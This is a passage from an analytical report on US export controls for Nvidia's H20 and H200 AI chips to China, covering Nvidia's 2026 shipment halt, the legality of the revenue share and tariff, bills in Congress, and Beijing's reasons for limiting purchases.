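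The licensing policy remained in place throughout. *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer published by Business Standard on 26 November, still described the H200 as a chip Nvidia could sell to China under case-by-case licences. By early December there were no public reports that shipments had resumed, even though Huang was back in charge.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

China's reluctance to accept the chips may partly explain the halt. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt. With hundreds of thousands of chips sitting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. But it had just sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in three months and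 could have kept selling whatever Beijing let in, so Beijing's resistance alone does not explain why Nvidia stopped.

The timing suggests that political pressure at home mattered more. Nvidia announced the halt a week after Huang's resignation, while US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Harvey Jones, the new board chair, told analysts on the same call that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

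Nvidia could also afford to stop the H200 sales. Kress said on the call that demand for newer chips such as Vera Rubin exceeded supply, and that the remote access rule would therefore not reduce the company's total revenue. By the same reasoning, losing a few billion dollars in H200 sales probably would not reduce it either.

Members of Congress kept pressing Nvidia after the halt, questioning Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day. They said afterwards that nobody at the company was really in charge of export compliance. Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip-making company", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). In testimony prepared for a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang answered that Nvidia has a team that works to keep its technology from bad actors.

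No public evidence shows that the government told Nvidia to stop. A private request is possible, because officials can discourage a company without leaving a record, especially if the company needs their approval for other sales. But the House was attacking the Commerce Department for approving these sales, so if the department had asked Nvidia to end them, it would have had an obvious reason to say so.

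### What Washington changed and what Nvidia decided

Washington reversed its H200 policy once, by the definition used for the H20, when BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. Trump's post came 38 days earlier but did not authorise any shipments. The licences that followed carried out the new policy, so they do not count as a separate reversal.

At the time of Nvidia's halt, 306 days after the rule, the US government still let approved customers buy the H200 on conditions, roughly as Trump had told Xi it would. The government had not changed what Nvidia was allowed to sell, so the halt was not a US reversal like the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, which took back access Washington had granted.

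The distinction may not matter much to a Chinese company planning a data centre. It needed a licence from Washington, import approval from Beijing and a supplier willing to ship, and by late November it had lost the supplier. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus professor of economics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, concluded that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". Huang had done more than anyone else to open the Chinese market, and his week or so out of the job showed how much had depended on him.

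### The dispute in Washington and the question of Blackwell

The H200 policy had opponents in both parties from the start. On 21 January 2026, six days after BIS published its rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by Mast to tighten control of AI chip exports. The bill would require a licence to export chips above a set level of processing power and ban sales to countries of concern of chips above a second, higher level. Congress could also block an individual licence by passing a joint resolution. Mast compared the arrangement to how the United States handles arms sales.

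David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. He shared a complaint that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and added, "Correct". But Mast said his final text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, according to Roll Call. Departments often give such help on bills they dislike, so this is only weak evidence of disagreement inside the government. Dhar reported clearer evidence: officials within the administration, as well as members of Congress, faulted the Commerce Department for staying too close to Nvidia.

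Sacks was defending the president's freedom to loosen or tighten controls, and Mast's bill would have reduced that freedom mainly by making it easier to refuse sales. Neither man proposed making China's access more dependable.

The administration's actions on Blackwell chips were more consistent than Trump's remarks. In August 2025 he said he might negotiate over a weakened version. Nvidia later pressed for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times. The January rule left Nvidia's flagship Blackwells under a presumption of denial, and its 50% cap would also exclude a weakened Blackwell made only for China.

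Restrictions on which chips can be sold to China will be harder to maintain as newer chips are released. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it, and two generations behind by November 2026. If the reason for allowing the sales was that the United States kept better chips for itself, the same reasoning will eventually apply to Blackwell.

Congress, however, may push to restrict sales. In December 2025, Meeks introduced a bill to ban sales of the H200 and stronger chips to countries of concern. He is in line to lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

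## How binding were the deals in law, and what did the payments change?

Officials set the terms for the H20 and H200 without a vote in Congress and could have undone every step the same way. The legal instrument they used determined how quickly they could do so and whether anyone could object. The table is ordered from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo | Steps in the H20 and H200 deals |
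|---|---|---|
| Public statement or private understanding | Another statement, at any time | The July 2025 assurance on the H20, the 15% share, Trump's December 2025 post on the H200 |
| Letter requiring a licence | Another letter | The April 2025 notice on the H20 |
| Licence | A decision by BIS, without notice | The H20 licences of August 2025, the H200 licences of 2026 |
| BIS rule | A new rule, which can take effect on publication | The move to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
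| Tariff proclamation | A new proclamation by the president | The 25% charge |
| Treaty | Probably just the president's decision to withdraw | None |
| Statute | A vote of both chambers, plus the president's signature or a two-thirds override | None |

The 15% payment is in the top row because the government never published a regulation requiring it. The H20 notice of April 2025 had more force because BIS can require a licence for one company's product by notifying that company. Nvidia's H20 sales stopped as soon as the notice was issued.

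A licence is less solid than it looks, because BIS regulations allow the agency to revise, suspend or revoke one without notice. The licence also belongs to the exporter, so a Chinese company that plans a data centre around Nvidia's licence has no rights under it. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* entitles applicants, but not buyers, to learn the status of an application and the reason for any refusal. It also records Congress's non-binding view that BIS should generally decide within 30 days.

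Going to court would not help a buyer much. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. Someone with a constitutional claim can still sue the government. A buyer could also try suing Nvidia for breach of contract, but companies that sell controlled goods usually write contracts that excuse them if the government blocks delivery.

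In most areas of American government, rules are slower to change than licences because agencies must publish a draft and take comments, but export controls are an exception. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS issued it. Officials can also abandon a rule well before they repeal it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the remote access rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had already said it would not enforce.

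The president can end a tariff with a signature, but imposing one takes longer because the law requires an investigation first. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, yet Trump left a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2019 without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress. Lawmakers evidently thought the NATO treaty needed a statute to protect it, which is why the table puts statutes last.

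The English Crown borrowed more easily after 1688 because it could no longer change its agreements without Parliament. Buyers of the H200 had no such protection, though the law did restrict how the US government could charge for the sales.

### Was the 15% legal?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM challenged a federal tax on premiums it had paid to foreign insurers to cover goods on their way abroad. The Court held that even a general tax may not fall on goods in export transit, rejecting the government's argument that the tax was acceptable because it did not single out exports.

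Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, an exporter challenged a harbour charge of 0.125% of its cargo's value. The government called the charge a fee for using the port. The Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses the harbour. The government can charge exporters for a service if the fee roughly matches that service. In the 1870s, for example, the Court had upheld a small charge for stamps marking tobacco for export.

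The 15% share fails that test badly. If the price of an H20 doubled, Nvidia would owe twice as much, even though BIS would have done no more work on the licence. Trump also described haggling over the percentage, which suggests that it was not based on the cost of that work.

The government had two possible defences. The first was that TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, so an H20 shipped directly from there to China may never have been "exported from any State". This argument is serious, and the harbour case doesn't settle it because the goods in that case left from American ports. The second was that Nvidia agreed to pay, which seems weaker because Nvidia could not sell the chips without the government's permission.

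Neither defence does much to overcome the second legal obstacle, the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license". The ban (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)) covers re-exports as well as exports, so it applies whichever route the chips take. Officials could have said that they were charging for sales rather than for applications, but that argument is hard to defend if the payment was a condition of the licences, as the Financial Times's sources said.

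*Public Law 96-72* (1979) made it American policy to use export controls, "including license fees", to get other countries to lift their own restrictions on supplies. Lawmakers therefore knew that licence fees could serve as a bargaining tool, but the current law forbids them.

People raised legal doubts as soon as the deal became public. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reported that it was unclear which presidential power the agreement rested on and whether the payment was a tax. Fortune reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, promised to ask for the deal's legal basis. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether the deal amounted to a direct tax on exports.

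The closest thing to a legal opinion on the public record came from Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks said Teter had warned the company there was "no legal or constitutional way" to hand over its profits. Teter spoke under oath, as Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* noted, but behind closed doors, so the public has only Meeks's account.

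Meeks's account and the press coverage of it mention no court challenge to either charge. The lack of one would not be surprising, since IBM and United States Shoe sued to get their money back, while Nvidia probably never paid the 15%. Nvidia also had little to gain from suing the officials who decided its applications. Huang wrote to the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully."

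### How the 25% became an import tariff

The Constitution lets the federal government tax imports freely, so the administration arranged for H200s to be imported into the United States. Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff took effect the next day, as did the BIS rule that opened case-by-case review. The tariff covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X, among other chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*.

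The payment depends on both documents. A Chinese company might buy an H200 for $27,000, for example. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the shortest route would be directly to China. But the January rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and only after an American laboratory has tested the chips. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chip into the United States, where customs charges 25% of its import value, or at most $6,750. The chip then leaves under a BIS licence, and the government charges nothing for the export.

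The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses, so Nvidia would pay no tariff if the same chip were going to a data centre in Texas. In practice, the tariff falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

Importers that re-export goods can usually reclaim nearly all of the duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out for these chips. It also closes a possible loophole in foreign trade zones, where companies can store or process goods before customs treats them as imported. A company can sometimes pay less duty by turning a part into a different product inside the zone, but customs fixes the tariff treatment of these chips when they enter the zone.

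The official reasoning does not fit this arrangement well. Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. According to the proclamation, the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on foreign suppliers. But an H200 imported for testing and then shipped to China does not increase that dependence. The proclamation's findings and orders do not mention China. The Commerce Department had not published the report behind the findings when the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

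Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports Meeks's claim that the administration turned to the import route after Teter objected to a direct charge. This is again one opponent's account of a closed session, but it does explain why chips made in Taiwan and sold to China have to pass through the United States.

The tariff is still on much firmer legal ground than the 15%. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* predicted that it would face less legal scrutiny. A 1976 case supports that view, since the Supreme Court unanimously upheld fees on imported oil that President Gerald Ford had also imposed under Section 232. A challenger could argue that the tariff is really an export tax, because it applies to chips precisely when they are going to leave the country, and the *IBM* decision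 would support that argument. A court might accept it, but judges have usually given presidents broad discretion under Section 232, and an importer would have to bring the case.

The change gave Nvidia and its customers a published rate that also applied to AMD. This was an improvement on a percentage that two men had settled in conversation, but it did not give anyone a right to buy the chips. The president can change the tariff at any time, the commerce secretary can exempt further uses, and BIS can still refuse the licence.

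### Did the revenue give Washington a reason to keep selling?

A government that earns money from a sale has a reason to allow the next one. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, criticised the H20 deal on these grounds. He said the government's share of H20 revenue would tempt the Commerce Department to approve licences for the money, according to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), a summary of an interview. But Chinese buyers might trust the supply more if the US Treasury lost money whenever it stopped.

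The amounts are too small for this to work. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. A 25% tariff on those sales would bring in at most $0.6 billion, because customs charges it on the import value, which may be lower than the price in China. Four such quarters would bring in at most $2.4 billion in tariffs. The administration requested $1.1 trillion for discretionary defence spending in 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so a year of chip tariffs would cover about 0.2% of it.

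The total could be larger if Nvidia also paid the tariff on chips it had not yet sold. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, though that number is very uncertain. If all of them passed through the United States at a value of $27,000 each, the tariff on them would be about $4 billion. The government collects the tariff when a chip enters the United States and keeps the same amount whether or not Beijing then lets the chip into China.

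The administration had to weigh this revenue against the political damage of continuing the sales, which both Republicans and Democrats were attacking. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such pressure can't be measured in dollars, but an administration that needs Congress to pass a trillion-dollar defence budget has good reason to care more about the senators than about $0.6 billion a quarter.

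Officials' actions also suggest that money was not the main consideration. Alibaba sought roughly 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At up to $6,750 each, the other 875,000 could have brought in up to $5.9 billion in tariffs, although Nvidia and AMD might not have been able to supply them all. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, there was no public sign that Washington asked it to resume. Trump and Vice President JD Vance did press Nvidia's directors that month, but to reinstate Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

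Besides the payments to the Treasury, Nvidia donated to Trump's White House ballroom. Huang told members of Congress that the company had given $25 million before it received approval for the H200, The New Republic reported. Meeks alleges that the administration solicited the gift during discussions with the company about chip exports. Tom's Hardware noted that Meeks gave no evidence that the gift was a condition of the licences. A gift made before the approval gives the government no financial reason to keep the sales going afterwards.

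Critics of the payments argue instead that if Nvidia could pay to have a security restriction lifted, the restriction was for sale, and the government may ask for more next time. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the H200 decision, one speaker said that officials had come to see such exports less as national security matters and more as commercial transactions. Harrell worried that the government would extend the charge to other products, such as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

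The record partly supports this argument. The share rose from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the H200 within four months. Under the second phase announced in the proclamation, the government may also impose broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate once trade negotiations end. The law would probably allow a higher rate on the H200 too. Trump doubled the Section 232 tariff on Turkish steel in 2018, five months after imposing it, and a federal appeals court upheld the increase.

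But if the critics were right, there should have been more bargaining than there was. Press reports in November 2026 still gave the H200 tariff as 25%, ten months after it began. The administration also never agreed to a deal on Blackwell, so it was apparently unwilling to lift some restrictions, at least for the payments on offer.

A Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that the price might rise on the next chip, and that the revenue would not protect its supply if American politicians turned against the sales. The payment may even have made such a turn more likely by making the sales easier to attack. Meeks said the arrangement had "put our national security up for sale".

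### Would Congress make the policy more binding?

Congress could make chip policy more binding by writing it into statute. It had not done so by early December 2026, but several proposals were moving through Congress with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

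The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority, but Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece, says this happened after Huang met Trump. BIS then adopted part of the idea in its January conditions. Because the priority is now a BIS condition rather than a statute, officials can remove it without a vote in Congress.

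Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his version into the Senate defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House committee's text would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, but this power is limited because the president can veto the resolution. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, and in 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the Senate failed to override.

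A later draft goes much further and, according to Lau and colleagues, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A president could then no longer offer those chips to Beijing without persuading Congress to change the law. The White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but it had not endorsed the bill.

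The Senate version also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced processors to make smuggling harder. This would bind companies more than the government, because officials could still approve or refuse any sale. Better tracking might make sales to China easier to defend, since a seller could show where its chips had gone. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The third measure in the Senate text, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, so it too aims to deny China technology.

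The proposed chip restrictions looked fairly likely to pass. Both party leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the same outlet that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military spending. But Legal 500 warned that the bill's own passage was uncertain, with the parties divided over spending and Iran.

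A ban in statute can last a long time. In 1998 Congress used the defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A former congressman who voted for the change argues in the Townhall article that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He opposes the current bills, so he has a reason to stress the damage. Congress did not give the president back the power to relax those rules until January 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China.

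Congress has also protected foreign buyers' access to American exports by law. After President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 and American farmers lost business, Congress protected existing crop contracts in the Futures Trading Act of 1982. The president generally can't block deliveries due within 270 days of announcing an embargo if the foreign buyer signed the contract before the announcement, except in a war or national emergency. None of the chip bills before Congress in December 2026 would give Nvidia or its Chinese customers similar protection.

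## Why did China hold back from buying chips it was offered?

Chinese buyers had reason to be wary of American chips because they had no legal protection if the US government reversed its policy again. Many Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway. The Chinese government held them back from buying the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, mostly through private instructions that anonymous sources described to reporters. Officials rarely gave reasons, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they blocked and what they allowed.

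### Security complaints about the H20

Beijing began to object soon after Nvidia announced in July 2025 that H20 sales could resume. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden means of controlling a device remotely. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025).

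The CAC based its complaint on American sources. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Members of Congress had proposed such tracking in the Chip Security Act, and the White House had just suggested exploring it in its AI Action Plan. But these proposals were not evidence that the H20 already had tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely.

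A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for the violations at issue. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse for Nvidia. In 2023 the CAC took less than two months to fail the American memory chip maker Micron in such a review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products. The CAC does not appear to have published any such finding about the H20.

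Chinese officials relied on informal pressure. They sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, warning most strongly against using it for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop new orders until it had finished a security review, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, sent a similar request.

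The Financial Times traced this pressure to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said in July that the United States should "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Il Sole 24 Ore reported that senior figures in China found his comments offensive. Lutnick had also told Beijing that the sales were meant to make China dependent, and a government that believed him would want to limit them even if it wasn't insulted.

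The remark was probably not the main cause, though. A source close to the regulators said it gave officials "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips, according to Fudzilla. The site also reported that testing of Huawei and Cambricon chips had increased during the American ban that began in April.

In September regulators barred the largest technology companies from buying any of Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the latest US controls. Several companies had already started testing that chip and had to stop, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

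### Limits on the H200

When Trump offered the H200 in December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200 order, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, a Croatian summary of Reuters reporting. Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025) reported that buyers would also have to explain why domestic suppliers couldn't meet their needs. Officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they expected to need and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware.

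In early January, Chinese officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. In *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, Nusca (2026) read this as a sign that Beijing would soon require companies to buy domestic chips. The following week, as Washington was issuing its rule on H200 licences, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip was not permitted. On 13 January officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A source quoted in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* called this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the restrictions would last.

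Beijing's decision hurt suppliers much as the American H20 decision had hurt Nvidia. Makers of H200 parts had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March, but some had stopped production by 17 January, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

Accounts of the next two months conflict. Reuters reported that China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first shipments going to three internet companies (cited in Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Asked about this on 29 January, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred reporters to the relevant authorities (Wallstreetcn, *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200*, 2026). But after visiting China that month, Huang said Beijing had not yet decided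 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*).

In March Huang said he had permission from both governments and was restarting H200 production. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian responded that she was not aware of the situation, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *陸企能買輝達H200晶片了*. Perhaps Beijing had agreed to the imports in principle but still had to approve each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* later reported that every order needed the NDRC's approval.

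By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but they pulled back after new guidance from Beijing. According to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*, one source told Reuters that changes on the American side had partly prompted the guidance, though it was unclear what had changed. It may have been the limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, since US officials had been considering caps in March, but no public evidence connects the cap to the guidance.

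Another source described pressure within Beijing to block the orders or vet them closely. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply chain security, and officials across the government were looking for foreign dependencies to remove.

### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing began to let small batches in over the summer. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report in The Information for these details.

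ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each. To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted them to keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland, though they could use those chips in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Neither company had a data centre there, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, so the permission was of little use.

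Reuters reported in November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If Washington allowed each company 75,000 to 100,000 chips, the roughly 10,000 that several large internet companies had obtained were only 10% to 13% of the limit.

At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price a year earlier. Eight chips at the reported licensed price of $27,000 each would cost $216,000, although a server also contains other expensive parts. Buyers content with Chinese-made chips would hardly have supported such high prices for the H200, although James had argued in August that it was already too late for Nvidia because those chips had cornered the Chinese market.

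### Four explanations

Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off supply again, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, suspected that the chips had been tampered with, or been bargaining for better ones. Each motive would lead Beijing to make somewhat different choices.

| Motive | Chips Beijing would let in | What would make it let in more |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of another cut-off | Those for work where American chips help most | A supply commitment that Washington could not easily withdraw |
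| Protecting domestic chipmakers | Those that Chinese companies cannot match or make in sufficient numbers | A shortage of good domestic chips |
| Suspicion of tampering | Those for work that is not sensitive | Technical proof that the chips are safe |
| Bargaining for better chips | Very few | An offer of Blackwell or another concession |

The January customs block and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are consistent with all four motives. At the time, Reuters' sources could not tell whether Beijing wanted to help domestic chipmakers, was still working out restrictions, or wanted leverage in talks with Washington.

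Beijing's treatment of different chips suggests that it was protecting its own chipmakers. China says its chips already match the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, as Tom's Hardware noted in February, and Beijing tried to keep both out. It made exceptions for the stronger H200, mainly for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. The proposal to tie H200 orders to purchases of domestic chips also fits this explanation. Lutnick gave the same explanation in April 2026, telling senators that Beijing was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". He had an interest in blaming Beijing for the stalled sales, but he was probably right.

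The timing also supports this explanation. While the US banned the H20, Chinese chipmakers did not have to compete with new legal supplies of it. Beijing raised barriers just after Washington lowered its own, in the summer of 2025 and again in January 2026.

Fear of another cut-off is harder to separate from protection, because a government with this fear would also save American chips for training and support the domestic suppliers it would need if American sales stopped. The search for foreign dependencies and the guidance of May 2026 suggest that American unreliability played some part, although the link between the guidance and American changes comes from one anonymous source. But a buyer who expects supplies to stop should also stock up while it can, and Beijing left hundreds of thousands of chips across the border. Beijing's response to a binding supply commitment would have shown which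 motive mattered more, but Washington never offered one.

There is better evidence that fear of tampering was not the main reason. Business Standard reported that officials in Beijing were uneasy about hidden vulnerabilities because H200s had to pass through the United States. Yet the CAC had alleged that the H20 had backdoors more than five months before the US required any chip to take that route. Beijing later let ByteDance and Tencent bring H200s into the mainland to train advanced AI models, which are among their most valuable products. It would hardly have done so if it thought the chips were compromised. Officials may still have worried about government systems, about which they gave their strongest warnings.

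The case that China held back as a bargaining tactic is even weaker. The Beijing summit in May 2026 was an obvious occasion for a deal, but hardly any H200s had shipped by mid-July. Beijing then let some chips in even though Washington had not agreed to sell Blackwell.

China's public statements don't mention a trade for better chips either. In 2025 the Commerce Ministry denied that the United States had lifted its ban on the H20 at China's request. On 17 November 2026, Guo accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". When a reporter asked him six days later whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced chips, he said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to the state-run Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Beijing's behaviour does not suggest that it was holding out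 for Blackwell chips, though diplomats might well keep such a request private.

### Why companies and the government disagreed

By mid-January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered at least two million H200s, which would have cost about $54 billion. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies that expect rationing may order more than they need, so these totals probably overstate demand. Still, the risk of a cut-off clearly did not deter the companies from ordering.

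They also objected when Washington restricted their access. When the US issued its remote access rule in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

An example shows when it makes sense to buy from an unreliable supplier. Suppose a company saves 10 units of money a year by using American chips instead of domestic ones. If the supply stops, the company must spend 25 units to switch to domestic chips and rewrite its software. Let h be the chance of a cut-off in any given year.

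The company saves 10 in the first year. It saves another 10 in the second year only if the supply has not stopped, which has a probability of 1 − h, and so on. Its expected savings are

10 + 10(1 − h) + 10(1 − h)² + … = 10/h

The company gains from buying if its expected saving, 10/h, is greater than 25, so the yearly risk, h, must be below 40%. At a 20% risk, it expects to save 50 and comes out 25 ahead. At 50%, it expects to save 20 and loses 5.

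After the first controls of October 2022, Washington cut off Nvidia chips made for China in October 2023 and April 2025. Two cut-offs in about four years give an h of roughly 0.5 a year, and counting Nvidia's own halt in November 2026 would raise it to about 0.7. Two or three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and the savings and switching costs are invented, but on these figures the risk is high enough to matter.

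The example understates the benefit of buying, because chips a company already has keep working after a cut-off. If those chips save the company 10 a year for two more years, its expected savings rise to 10/h + 20. That is at least 30 even if a cut-off is certain in the first year, so buying is always worthwhile. The CAC's complaint about remote shutdown matters because if Washington could switch off chips already sold, the company could lose those two extra years of savings.

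A company can also use both kinds of chip. Suppose it spends 2 a year keeping its software running on some domestic chips, which cuts its switching cost from 25 to 10. Buying American chips for the rest of its work is then worthwhile if 8/h is greater than 10, which means h is below 0.8. Beijing's proposal to bundle H200s with domestic chips would have pushed companies towards this kind of insurance.

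The government also has to consider Chinese chipmakers, which lose revenue and experience when their customers buy from Nvidia. If that loss is worth 5 a year, the country saves only 5 a year from the American chips, and in the original example buying is worthwhile only if the yearly risk, h, is below 20%. At a yearly risk of 30%, the company would want to buy and the government would want to stop it, even if they agreed on how unreliable Washington was.

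## How reliable was access for countries other than China?

Chinese buyers had to deal with both the US and Chinese governments, and it is hard to say how much of their trouble came from the US side. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are a clearer test of American reliability, because their governments wanted American chips and their access depended almost entirely on the US government. A sharing promise would also have to reach countries like these early, since they are on good terms with the United States and cannot make comparable chips.

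Under the October 2023 controls, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but not to Malaysia or Singapore unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

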